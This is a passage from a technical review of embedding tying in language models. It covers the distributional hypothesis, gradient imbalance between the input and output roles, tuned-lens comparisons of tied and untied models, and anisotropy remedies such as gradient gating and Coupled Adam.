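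Assylbekov and Takhanov did not train a model with plain tying, so their results do not measure how much reflection improves on it. On the MEN test, plain tying lowered the correlation for Press and Wolf's text8 vectors by 24 percent, while reflected tying lowered it for Assylbekov and Takhanov's vectors by 11 percent. This comparison is rough because the untied baselines were very different (0.66 and 0.24), and Assylbekov and Takhanov adjusted the learning rate for the tied model only.

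The reflection stops tokens from predicting themselves but leaves the scores symmetric. Flipping the second coordinate in the three-token example lowers the score of "Obama" with itself from 1 to 0.28, while "Barack" and "Obama" still score 0.8 in both directions. This symmetry doesn't hurt word2vec, because its window ignores word order. A model that predicts the next token needs an asymmetric step, such as the rotation.

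### Two kinds of similarity between tokens

Rotations and reflections leave all distances unchanged, so tokens close together for reading are also close together for predicting. In *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024) ask when the same neighbours suit both roles, and they define two relations between tokens.

Two tokens are semantically equivalent if swapping one for the other in any text leaves the probabilities of the token to be predicted unchanged. They are conditionally equivalent if both are equally probable in every context. Bertolotti and Cazzola use "empty" and "full" to illustrate both relations. The missing word in "the ? of water is half empty" is probably "glass" or "cup", and replacing "empty" with "full" doesn't change that. After "the glass of water is half", the two words are about equally likely. Antonyms can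 count as semantically equivalent because the definition concerns a word's effect on predictions, not its meaning in the usual sense.

The distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954, holds that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings. Bertolotti and Cazzola formalize it as the claim that two tokens are semantically equivalent exactly when they are conditionally equivalent. A weaker version replaces "equivalent" with "similar" in both places.

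They then connect conditional equivalence to the output embeddings. If a perfect model gives tokens a and b the same probability after every context, their logits must be equal, so (u_a − u_b) · h = 0 for every context vector h. If d of these context vectors are linearly independent, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so u_a must equal u_b. The proof is sound and applies to any network whose output layer has no bias.

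The corresponding theorem for input embeddings is much weaker. It assumes a model with a single simplified attention layer and concludes that, for semantically equivalent tokens a and b,

‖e_a − e_b‖ ≤ 2 min_ρ max(‖X_ρ,a‖, ‖X_ρ,b‖)

Here ρ is the surrounding text, and X_ρ,a is the matrix of input embeddings for that text with a in it. The inequality holds for every pair of tokens, equivalent or not, because the distance between two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, and a vector is never longer than the norm of a matrix that contains it as a row. It therefore does not support Bertolotti and Cazzola's conclusion that the two embeddings must be close. Layers can also map different input vectors to the same context vector, so two tokens can have the same effect without having the same input embedding.

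The way models learn gives a better reason to expect such tokens to be close. *Context Staircase* (2026) splits the gradient of a transformer's input embeddings by the route it takes through the model. The gradient from the direct path updates a token's input embedding according to which tokens follow it, and early in training the feed-forward sublayers add the same kind of signal. Tokens followed by the same tokens should therefore receive similar updates.

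Bertolotti and Cazzola argue that tying suits data in which the distributional hypothesis holds. If two tokens have the same effect on what the model predicts but occur in different contexts, their vectors should be close as inputs and far apart as outputs, and a shared matrix can't satisfy both requirements.

### Tests with artificial and natural text

Bertolotti and Cazzola tested this on a small artificial language they call EXor. Each text is a string of seven binary digits followed by a letter, E if the number of ones is even and D if it is odd. The model sees the string with one digit hidden and has to restore that digit. Each digit also has two spellings. A one appears as 1A or 1B with equal probability, while a zero appears as 0A 10% of the time and as 0B 90% of the time.

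The two spellings of a digit have the same effect on the answer, so both pairs are semantically equivalent. Only 1A and 1B are also conditionally equivalent. The best possible accuracy is about 70 percent, because no model can guess the spelling of a one better than chance, or the spelling of a zero more than 90 percent of the time.

Bertolotti and Cazzola trained a one-layer transformer with four-dimensional embeddings five times with tying and five times without. In the untied model, the input embeddings of each pair (0A and 0B, 1A and 1B) moved together, but on the output side only 1A and 1B did. In the tied model, 1A and 1B came together faster than in the untied model, but 0A and 0B did not settle close to each other. Bertolotti and Cazzola present the accuracies as curves.

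| Spellings in the data | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | One layer, width 4 | Tied slightly worse |
| Only 1A and 1B (hypothesis holds) | One layer, width 4 | Tied slightly better at first, untied catches up |
| Only 0A and 0B (hypothesis fails) | One layer, width 4 | Untied much better |
| Both pairs | Two layers, width 32 | No clear difference |

Small LSTMs and networks without attention or recurrence behaved much like the small transformer. In the larger transformer, the untied version no longer did better than the tied one, which surprised Bertolotti and Cazzola. They suggest that the larger model's extra parameters compensated for the tying.

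They also trained a three-layer transformer on BookCorpus, a 5-gigabyte collection of English sentences from books. They gave each of 100 common tokens, such as "the" and "time", a second identity, and replaced each occurrence with one of the two at random. Each token's two identities moved together in both matrices of the untied model and in the shared matrix of the tied one. The tied model was slightly more accurate at first, but the untied model caught up within the ten epochs, with all accuracies near 24 or 25 percent.

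This test confirms that equivalent tokens get similar vectors in natural text. The pairs were constructed to satisfy the hypothesis, so the test does not show whether ordinary English tokens satisfy it. Bertolotti and Cazzola advise tying only when the hypothesis holds, but concede that checking this for a given dataset may be infeasible. They suspect that English satisfies only the weak version, which would make tying useful early in training and harmful later, when finer distinctions matter. The comparison by Fedus and colleagues fits the prediction of an early benefit, but full sharing did no clear harm even though it lost its early lead.

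### Frequency and word order

In the EXor experiment, 0A and 0B differ only in how common they are. Wherever a zero fits, 0B is nine times as probable as 0A, so its logit must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. A bias (one extra number per token in the output layer) could supply this difference without changing any vector. Bertolotti and Cazzola's output layer has no bias, but they mention that their definition could be loosened to allow tokens whose probabilities are always in the same proportion.

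With this looser definition, the hypothesis is hard to break in any task where the model sees the text on both sides of the gap, as it does in EXor and in BERT. Take two tokens a and b that could fill one position, a token y at another position, and the rest of the text r. Bayes' rule gives

p(a | r, y) / p(b | r, y) = [p(y | r, a) / p(y | r, b)] × [p(a | r) / p(b | r)]

If a and b are semantically equivalent, the first bracket equals 1, so y does not affect the probability of a relative to b. The same is true of every other position. If none of the probabilities is zero, a and b therefore occur in the same ratio in every context, and the converse also holds. In this kind of task, the two roles can conflict only because of frequency or because some tokens are similar without being equivalent.

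Models that predict the next token lack this protection. Their output embeddings have to reflect the text before a token, while their input embeddings have to reflect its effect on the text after it, and Bayes' rule does not link the two. For example, either "a" or "an" can follow "she bought", and the choice depends on a word that the model has not yet seen. The output embeddings of "a" and "an" can therefore be nearly the same, apart from frequency. As inputs, however, the two words lead to different predictions, since "an" should rule out "pear" and "a" should rule out "apple". BERT avoids this conflict because it sees "apple" when it fills the gap in "she bought ? apple", so the two words need different vectors in both roles.

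"Am" and "is" differ in the opposite way. They follow different subjects, so a model that has just read "I" must score them very differently. But many of the same words can follow either one, such as "not", "going" and "happy".

A tied model with enough coordinates can still handle such pairs. Suppose the shared vectors are (1, 0, 1) for "a" and (1, 0, −1) for "an", and the context vector after "she bought" is (3, 1, 0.05). The logits are 3.05 and 2.95, so the two words are almost equally probable even though their vectors are 2 apart. The third coordinate hardly affects the prediction, but the first layer can use it to tell the words apart. Bertolotti and Cazzola's theorem about output embeddings rules this out only when the model is perfect and the tokens have exactly equal probabilities.

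Such coordinates use up part of the width, which matters a lot with four coordinates and much less with thousands. This may also be why tying did no harm in the EXor transformer of width 32, though that model also had an extra layer. Models with separate matrices seem to divide the space in a similar way. Elhage and colleagues found that input and output embeddings each used a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, and that some of these dimensions served both roles while others served only one.

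## Which of the two roles shapes the shared matrix?

In a tied model, the gradient of each token's vector is the sum of two parts, one from reading the token and one from predicting it. The shared matrix usually ends up closer to the output matrix of a comparable untied model than to its input matrix. Press and Wolf found this in recurrent networks, and Lopardo and colleagues found it in transformers. Lopardo and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that larger output gradients early in training cause this resemblance and that the resemblance makes the first layers less useful.

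### The two gradients

Suppose a model has read some text and produced the context vector h. Let y_k be 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for all others. The slope of the cross-entropy loss L with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − y_k. Since z_k = u_k · h, the gradient of the output embedding u_k is

∂L/∂u_k = (p_k − y_k) h

Gradient descent therefore moves the correct token's output embedding towards h and every other token's away from h in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 0, so every row of the output matrix changes at every step.

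The input embedding e_i of a token in the text affects the loss only through h. The gradient of h is

∂L/∂h = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) u_k

This is the average of the output embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the output embedding of the correct token. To get the gradient of e_i, training passes this vector back through the layers:

∂L/∂e_i = Jᵀ Σ_k (p_k − y_k) u_k

J is the Jacobian, a d-by-d matrix that gives the change in each coordinate of h for a small change in each coordinate of e_i. A token that does not occur in the text has no effect on h, so its input gradient is zero. Press and Wolf write the formula for the most recent word only, but in a transformer earlier tokens also receive input gradients.

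In the three-token example, the layers added (3, 3) to the shared vector of "Barack", which gave h = (4, 3). If "Obama" comes next, the gradients are as follows.

| Token | p_k − y_k | Gradient from predicting | Gradient from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 0.24 | (0.98, 0.73) | (−0.02, −0.11) |
| Obama | −0.33 | (−1.34, −1.00) | (0, 0) |
| the | 0.09 | (0.36, 0.27) | (0, 0) |

The layers in this example add the same vector to every input, so J is the identity matrix and the input gradient reaches "Barack" unchanged. Over the whole matrix, the output gradient is about 19 times as long as the input gradient. The layers in a real model can stretch or shrink the input gradient, so the ratio there may be very different.

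Press and Wolf predicted that the shared matrix should come to resemble an untied output matrix, because the output role updates more rows than the input role. In a tied model, only the row of the word just read receives both gradients. Words seldom repeat immediately, so the model usually gives that word a probability close to zero. This makes the output gradient small, and the row changes mainly through the input role. All other rows change only through the output role.

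Counting the rows that each role updates overstates the imbalance, because most of the output updates are tiny. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each wrong token a probability of about 1/50,000, so that token's row receives only that fraction of h, while the correct token's row receives almost all of h. Modern training also combines many positions in each step. OLMo-1B, for example, trains on about two million tokens per step, so every common token receives input gradients at every step. The difference in row counts matters mostly for rare tokens, which can go many steps without an input gradient but are pushed slightly away from the current context vectors at every step.

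Those small gradients can still add up. Press and Wolf used plain gradient descent, but most transformers train with Adam or a variant, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running measure of its recent size. A tiny gradient that keeps the same direction can therefore move a row about as fast as a large one.

### Comparing the matrices in recurrent networks

To test their prediction, Press and Wolf trained tied and untied versions of each model. For every matrix, they computed the cosine distance between the two words in each pair of their evaluation set. They then compared matrices by the rank correlation of these distances, which is 1 when both matrices order the pairs identically.

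| Matrices compared | Word2vec | Small LSTM | Large LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied output and tied | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

In both LSTMs, the tied matrix was clearly closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix. But the input role also affected it. In the large LSTM, the tied matrix had a correlation of 0.45 with the untied input matrix, compared with only 0.16 between the two untied matrices. In word2vec, the tied matrix did not closely resemble either untied matrix, probably because tying distorts its vectors.

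The LSTMs' untied input matrices may have been less well trained than their output matrices. In the small LSTM, the input matrices agreed less well with human similarity ratings on all five tests, for both training texts. On the MEN test with the text8 model, for example, the input vectors scored 0.26, while the output vectors and the tied vectors both scored 0.50. One reason may be that, under Press and Wolf's formula, an untied input row changes only when its word is the input. The tied matrix may therefore resemble the output matrix partly because the output matrix was better trained.

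### Comparing the matrices in transformers

Lopardo and colleagues compared three pairs of released transformers, each with one tied and one untied model:

- OLMo-1B (tied) and OLMo-1B-0724 (untied), which have the same core architecture.
- GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied), which trained on the same collection of text, the Pile.
- Qwen3-4B (tied) and Qwen3-8B (untied), which belong to the same family.

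Lopardo and colleagues fitted a rotation or a linear map before averaging the cosines, as they did when comparing untied input and output matrices. They also found each token's ten nearest neighbours in each matrix and calculated the share that the two lists had in common. This second measure needs no fitting, and they used it for Qwen3, where the two models have vectors of different widths.

| Pair | Measure | Untied output and tied | Untied input and tied | Untied input and untied output |
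|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Cosine after rotation | 0.669 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| OLMo | Cosine after linear map | 0.719 | 0.525 | 0.574 |
| OLMo | Shared neighbours | 0.733 | 0.496 | 0.455 |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia | Cosine after rotation | 0.507 | 0.376 | 0.456 |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia | Cosine after linear map | 0.637 | 0.507 | 0.518 |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia | Shared neighbours | 0.408 | 0.372 | 0.611 |
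| Qwen3 | Shared neighbours | 0.710 | 0.366 | 0.366 |

The tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix in every row. A fourth measure, which compares the whole network of nearest neighbours, gives the same result for all three pairs.

The models in each pair differ in more than tying. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset, and the Qwen3 models differ in size and possibly in training data. These differences should make the tied matrix less similar to both untied matrices, so they do not readily explain why it is closer to the output matrix. But they make the last column hard to compare with the other two, because its two matrices come from the same model.

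GPT-Neo's tied matrix shares 41 percent of its neighbours with Pythia's output matrix and 37 percent with Pythia's input matrix, so the advantage of the output side is small. Pythia's input and output matrices share 61 percent with each other. Here a token's neighbours seem to depend more on which model the matrix comes from than on which role it plays. Lopardo and colleagues also attribute the small effect to larger differences between these models. The models have different vocabularies, so the comparison covers only the 36,938 tokens they share.

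Each figure comes from a single training run per model. Without comparing the output matrices of two untied runs with each other, and likewise the input matrices, we can't tell whether 0.719 is close to the highest value two separate runs could reach, or whether 0.525 is low for an input matrix.

### Evidence from the Llama 3 family

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, give some independent evidence on both points. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair among the same 20,000 tokens in each Llama 3 model, then correlated these similarities between models. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter models tie their embeddings, while the 8-, 11- and 70-billion-parameter models do not. The correlations were high when they used the output matrices of the untied models, and low when they used the input matrices. The tied matrices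 of the small models therefore arrange tokens much as the output matrices of the larger models do.

The low correlations for input matrices suggest another reading of the OLMo result. If untied input matrices vary a lot from one model to the next, a tied matrix would not closely resemble any one of them, whatever shaped it. This applies only to the overall arrangement of the embeddings. When Lee and colleagues described each token as a weighted combination of its ten nearest neighbours, the weights were similar across Llama 3 models for input embeddings too. They did not know exactly what text each model had trained on, and they left the effect of tying for later work.

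Like Lopardo and colleagues, Guha (2026) found in *Representational Capacity* that a token's input and output vectors are largely perpendicular in untied models. The two matrices could still have structure in common. For example, the cosine between the tied OLMo matrix and the untied output matrix is only 0.014 before any rotation, yet their tokens have mostly the same neighbours. Guha also found that the similarities among a model's output vectors are distributed noticeably differently from those among its input vectors.

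However, the shared matrix differs in some ways from an untied output matrix. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found, in a separate set of training runs, that tied matrices spread their vectors over more directions than untied output matrices did and had lower average cosine similarity. It suggests this is because a tied matrix also has to serve as the input matrix.

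### How quickly the untied matrices change

Lopardo and colleagues used saved checkpoints of untied models to track how far each matrix moved from its random starting values. The table gives the average cosine between a token's vector at the start and later in training, so lower values mean more change.

| Model | Point in training | Input matrix | Output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B-0724 | 20,000 steps | 0.87 | 0.56 |
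| OLMo-7B | 50,000 steps | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-1B | End of training | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The output matrix changed more in all three models, and most of the difference arose early. In Pythia-1B, the output matrix's cosine similarity to its starting values had dropped to about 0.79 by the first checkpoint after the start, compared with 0.92 for the input matrix. The input matrix learned more slowly at first, but after about 4,000 steps both matrices changed at similar rates.

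The lengths of the vectors show the same pattern. After 10,000 steps, the untied input vectors of OLMo-1B were still about 0.8 to 1.0 long, close to their initial lengths. In the untied output matrix, vector length rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then fell. The tied matrix had a very similar curve. This comparison is visual, but it supports the view that the shared matrix takes on output-like features early.

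### How much of the gradient comes from each role

Lopardo and colleagues measured how the two roles compare when they share parameters, which the drift of untied matrices does not show. They trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradient from each role separately for the first 1,000 steps, without changing either. The output role accounted for about 70 percent of the combined gradient norm and the input role for about 30 percent. The output gradient was therefore roughly 2.3 times as large as the input gradient, a much smaller ratio than in the three-token example.

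These percentages describe the whole matrix. Rows with large gradients contribute most of the norm, so the balance for an individual token, especially a rare one, could be quite different. The measurement also stops after about two billion tokens of text. Lopardo and colleagues describe this early phase as critical, but they did not measure whether the imbalance continued.

### Does the gradient imbalance cause the resemblance?

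If larger output gradients make the shared matrix resemble an output matrix, increasing the input gradients should make it more like an input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues tested this by training tied OLMo-1B models, multiplying the input gradient by a constant before adding it to the output gradient. They then compared each shared matrix with the input and output matrices of OLMo-1B-0724 at the same training step.

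| Steps | Input gradient multiplied by | Cosine with untied input | Cosine with untied output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.172 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.173 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.173 | 0.190 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Where the figures changed, they moved in the predicted direction, and Lopardo and colleagues take this as proof that the gradient balance determines the structure of the shared matrix. But the changes are very small for such a large intervention. If the gradients otherwise kept their early sizes, multiplying the input gradient by five would raise its share of the norm from 30 to about 68 percent, giving the input role roughly the influence that the output role had before. Yet the shared matrix stayed far closer to the untied output matrix (0.369) than to the untied input matrix (0.222). With one run per setting, it is also unclear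 whether changes of 0.006 and 0.015 exceed the normal variation between runs.

The comparison with the input matrix had little chance of detecting an effect. The untied input matrix was still close to its random starting values after 10,000 steps, and there is no reason to expect another model's matrix to match those values. The fitted rotation also produces some agreement by chance. For two unrelated random matrices, the expected cosine after the best rotation is about 0.85 × √(d/V), or 0.17 with OLMo-1B's width of 2,048 and about 50,000 tokens. The measured cosine was practically the same at step 1,000 (0.172) and not far above it at step 10,000 (0.216). A better test would train long enough for the untied input matrix to develop its own structure.

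Scaling the gradient did not clearly improve the model either. After 10,000 steps, perplexity on the WikiText-2 test set rose slightly, from 35.71 to 36.64. Accuracy improved on some tasks, such as OpenBookQA (from 25.6 to 27.8 percent), and fell on others, such as BoolQ (from 57.6 to 54.8 percent). The two models scored almost the same on BLiMP, a test of grammar. Lopardo and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off between the two roles. The results are consistent with that interpretation, but also with the intervention having hardly any effect.

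Another explanation may be that the output role constrains the vectors more tightly. Bertolotti and Cazzola proved that a perfect model must give equally probable tokens the same output embedding, and no comparable requirement applies to input embeddings. Training could then move the shared matrix towards an output-like arrangement even if both gradients were equally large, while the layers adapted to whatever vectors they received. This would explain why multiplying the input gradient by five changed so little, and it would fit the low correlations that Lee and colleagues found between input matrices. No experiment has yet distinguished this explanation from the one based on gradient size.

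### What the tuned lens measures

Lopardo and colleagues argue that an output-like matrix gives the first layers poor input. Their evidence comes from the tuned lens, a method for decoding predictions from a model's intermediate states.

The simpler logit lens takes the state after some layer, applies the final normalisation, and multiplies the result by the output matrix, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This works badly when a model represents the same information in different directions at different depths. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, therefore added a learned correction for each layer ℓ:

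logits = W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ, A_ℓ is a d-by-d matrix and b_ℓ is a vector. The model itself stays fixed while A_ℓ and b_ℓ learn to match its final prediction. If p is the final distribution and q is the one from the lens, training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q:

D = Σ_k p_k log₂(p_k / q_k)

Early layers can't bring this to zero because their states lack information that later layers add. At the input layer of a model such as OLMo or Qwen3, the state is only the embedding of the current token, so the lens has no information about the earlier text.

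Lopardo and colleagues found that tied models have higher divergence than untied models at the input layer, even though their input embeddings already come from the output matrix. The table gives the approximate values in bits.

| Pair | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B and OLMo-1B-0724 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 25 | 12 |

The gap narrowed in later layers, and in the last two pairs the curves began to converge around layer 10. Lopardo and colleagues concluded that the first layer of a tied model contributes less to the prediction and that later layers have to compensate. They acknowledged that if later layers do compensate, the higher divergence may not be a meaningful drawback.

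### Are the lenses well trained?

Two of the values for tied models are suspiciously high. A lens that always gave all V tokens the same probability would have a divergence of log₂ V minus the entropy of the model's final prediction, which is at most log₂ V. That limit is 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and about 17.2 bits for Qwen3's roughly 152,000. The reported values, 17 and 25 bits respectively, are both higher, which would make these lenses worse than a uniform guess.

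A well-trained lens should not do that badly. In Qwen3, setting A_ℓ and b_ℓ to zero would make every logit zero and produce the uniform guess. If Lopardo and colleagues computed the divergence in the same direction as Belrose and colleagues, the high values suggest that training had not gone far enough. Lopardo and colleagues do not specify the direction, however, and the limit would not apply with p and q exchanged, because the divergence can then be very large when a lens gives some probability to tokens to which the model gives almost none.

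Incomplete training could also put tied models at a disadvantage. Belrose and colleagues start each lens with A_ℓ as the identity matrix and b_ℓ as zero, and train it for only 250 steps. At the input layer of a tied model, this starting lens is practically the model with its layers removed, so it tends to predict the token just read. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens makes this mistake in BLOOM and OPT-125M, where its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In an untied model, a token's input and output vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the starting lens doesn't have this tendency.

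Lopardo and colleagues trained the lenses in each comparison for the same number of steps. If those lenses also started from the same point, the lens for a tied model needed more correction. Part of the gap would then come from the lens rather than from the model's first layers.

Particular models show other signs of trouble. Belrose and colleagues kept GPT-Neo's last layer as part of the lens for that model, after earlier work found that the logit lens extracted little useful information from the GPT-Neo family. Lopardo and colleagues' formula does not include this layer. In both Qwen3 models, the divergence rose again in the final layers, although the states there should be the easiest to match to the final prediction.

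The OLMo comparison is more credible, because 9.2 and 7.0 bits are both well below the limit for a vocabulary of about 50,000. But it uses only one run of each model, the models were trained on different data, and the same starting point could have affected the result. Training the lenses until they stopped improving, or starting them from a uniform guess, would show how much of the 2.2-bit gap remains.

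### Later work

Lopardo and colleagues published their results only in July 2026, in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue, and there seem to be no direct replications yet. *Kronecker Embeddings* repeats the claim that the shared matrix is biased toward the output role but does not test it. Its experiment found that tokens with similar spelling cluster together in both tied and untied models, so this clustering does not depend on tying.

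Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Onóna*, also cite the early dominance of output gradients but do not measure it again. They compared a tied model of 142 million parameters with a version that had a separate output matrix, training both on the same number of tokens. The untied version had 39 million more parameters but finished with a slightly higher loss, 2.813 against 2.807. Each model was trained only once, so the difference may be noise, but there is no sign that an output-like input matrix raised the loss at that size.

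## Does tying crowd token vectors into a common direction?

During training, output embeddings tend to drift in a common direction, whether or not the model ties its matrices. The drift is limited to the output embeddings in an untied model, but tying extends it to the input embeddings because they are the same vectors. Tying therefore seems to crowd the input embeddings, but it is not the main cause of the drift and may reduce it in the output embeddings. The crowding seems to do little harm to the model's predictions.

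### Measuring anisotropy

Anisotropy is the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions. It can describe a model's input embeddings, its output embeddings or its hidden states, which are the vectors computed at each position and layer, including the context vector. Papers often call all three "embeddings", but a finding about one may not hold for the others. An average over an embedding matrix counts every token once, so it mostly reflects the many rare tokens, whereas an average over hidden states from real text counts every occurrence and mostly reflects common tokens.

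The usual measure is the mean cosine similarity over random pairs of vectors. Suppose that the token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and add to each of them a common vector c that is perpendicular to them all. The dot product of any two is now |c|², and each has length √(1 + |c|²), so every pair has the cosine

|c|² / (1 + |c|²)

A common vector of length 1 gives every pair a cosine of 0.5, and one of length 3 gives 0.9. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the embedding space has dimensions, so its vectors can't all be perpendicular. But random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the formula is still a good approximation for the average pair.

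The formula also relates the mean cosine to m, the average of all the vectors. If the vectors have about the same length L, the mean cosine is roughly (|m|/L)². A matrix whose mean vector is 0.8 times as long as a typical row therefore has a mean cosine of about 0.64.

Another common measure, which I'll call Iso, uses the sum Z(a) = Σ_i exp(a · s_i), where s_i is the vector of token i and a has length 1. Iso is the smallest value of Z over the eigenvectors of SᵀS divided by the largest, where S is the matrix with rows s_i. It is near 1 when the vectors are evenly spread. If the vectors share a component m and otherwise vary little along each direction, Iso is about exp(−|m|). Iso therefore depends on the absolute length of m, so doubling the length of every vector lowers it without changing any angle between them.

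IsoScore measures how evenly the vectors' variance is spread across dimensions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) points out that shifting the mean does not affect it. Adding the same vector c to every token vector can therefore raise the mean cosine from 0 to 0.9 without changing IsoScore.

### Why rare tokens drift

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) described token embeddings clustered in a narrow region away from the origin and traced the clustering to rare and unused tokens.

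The reason is easiest to see for a token that never occurs in the training text. It is never the correct answer, so its output embedding u affects the loss only by taking probability from other tokens. Lowering u · h therefore reduces the loss for any context vector h. If some direction has a negative dot product with every context vector, moving u further in that direction keeps reducing the loss, so no finite u minimizes it. The same direction works for every unused token, so their output embeddings all move that way.

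A rare token behaves almost the same way, because training pulls its output embedding toward the context vector only at the few positions where the token comes next and pushes it away at all the others. These pushes add up to a shift away from the average context vector. If the context vectors were spread evenly around zero, most of the pushes would cancel, so this mechanism works only if the hidden states are already somewhat anisotropic.

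Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, found that most of the anisotropy comes from a shift shared by all tokens. After subtracting the mean embedding, they found that the embeddings were nearly isotropic, so a round cloud some distance from the origin describes them better than a narrow cone. Biś and colleagues attributed the shift to a "common enemy effect", in which training moves one output embedding towards h and all the others away from it at each position.

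### Gating the gradients of rare tokens

In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the role of rare tokens by training a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103 and splitting its vocabulary into the most common 30 percent, the middle 50 percent and the rarest 20 percent. The rare tokens' vectors were the first to move away from the rest, and the others followed.

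They then kept the vectors of the rare tokens fixed at their random starting values. Iso rose from 0.293 to 0.739 for the whole vocabulary and from 0.426 to 0.840 for the common tokens, whose vectors were still being trained. Overall perplexity hardly changed (20.77 against 20.78), but perplexity for rare tokens rose from 814 to 3,018 because the model could no longer learn their vectors.

To find a less damaging intervention, Yu and colleagues split the gradient of a rare token's output embedding into three parts:

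- a pull towards contexts where that token comes next
- a push away from contexts where a more common token comes next
- a push away from contexts where another rare token comes next

Blocking only the push from other rare tokens raised Iso slightly, to 0.317. Blocking the push from common tokens made a much larger difference, and rare-token perplexity was almost ten times lower than when that push was active.

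Their method, adaptive gradient gating, weakens this push. It counts each token's occurrences over the last epoch and multiplies the push on a rare token by that token's average number of occurrences per training step, so a rare token that occurs once in a hundred steps receives 1 percent of the usual push. A second gate protects the rarest tokens from contexts that belong to slightly less rare ones. The table compares normal training with gating in their main experiment.

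| Measure | Normal | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Iso | 0.377 | 0.813 |
| Perplexity, common tokens | 13.30 | 13.35 |
| Perplexity, rare tokens | 438.67 | 75.39 |
| Perplexity, all tokens | 15.51 | 15.51 |
| Different rare tokens in generated text | 91 | 345 |

The human comparison text contained 300 different rare tokens. Gating made the model much better at predicting rare tokens and more varied in its use of them, but overall perplexity stayed the same because these tokens are so rare.

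### The part played by Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, argued that the common enemy effect can't explain the shift by itself. The pushes are many but small, and together they exactly balance the pull on the correct token:

Σ_k (p_k − y_k) h = (1 − 1) h = 0

The output gradients in the three-token example also add up to zero. Plain gradient descent multiplies them all by the same learning rate, so the individual vectors move but their average does not. Adding momentum doesn't change this.

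With Adam, the steps no longer cancel out, because Adam scales each token's gradient separately. Suppose it doubles the step for "Barack", whose gradient was (0.98, 0.73), and leaves the other two steps unchanged. The three steps then add up to (−0.98, −0.73) times the learning rate, so the average vector moves directly away from the context vector (4, 3).

In a real model, the scaling depends on how common a token is. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that Adam's running average of squared gradients was roughly proportional to token frequency, with linear fits explaining about 85 percent of the variation. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so a token 10,000 times rarer than another takes a step about 100 times as large per unit of gradient.

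Early in training, while a model with 50,000 tokens still gives them all about the same probability, training on balance pushes the vectors of tokens rarer than 1 in 50,000 away from the average context vector and pulls those of more common tokens towards it. Most of the vocabulary is rarer than that, because a few tokens make up much of any text. Adam mostly enlarges the pushes at this stage, so the rare tokens' vectors move too far for the pushes and pulls to cancel, and the mean token vector moves with them.

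### Coupled Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's running average of squared gradients with the mean over the vocabulary. All tokens then have the same effective learning rate, and the output steps cancel again. The rest of the model still trains with ordinary Adam.

They compared the two optimisers on GPT-2-style models with 125 to 760 million parameters, training each configuration three times on 5 to 20 billion tokens. They also trained models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters once each, on up to 210 billion tokens. The table gives some of the results, with ordinary Adam first and Coupled Adam second. The relative mean is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the token vectors.

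| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative mean | Test loss | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82 → 0.03 | 3.03 → 2.97 | 34.6% → 35.0% |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.73 → 0.01 | 2.68 → 2.65 | 38.5% → 39.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.45 → 0.03 | 2.433 → 2.448 | 40.2% → 39.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.43 → 0.09 | 2.278 → 2.277 | 44.6% → 44.7% |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.40 → 0.06 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 45.1% → 44.1% |
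| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 → 0.14 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 49.0% → 49.2% |

If the token vectors have similar lengths, a relative mean of 0.82 corresponds to a mean cosine of about 0.67, and a relative mean of 0.41 corresponds to about 0.17. Coupled Adam removed most of the shift at every size, which is strong evidence that Adam's separate scaling of each token causes the shift.

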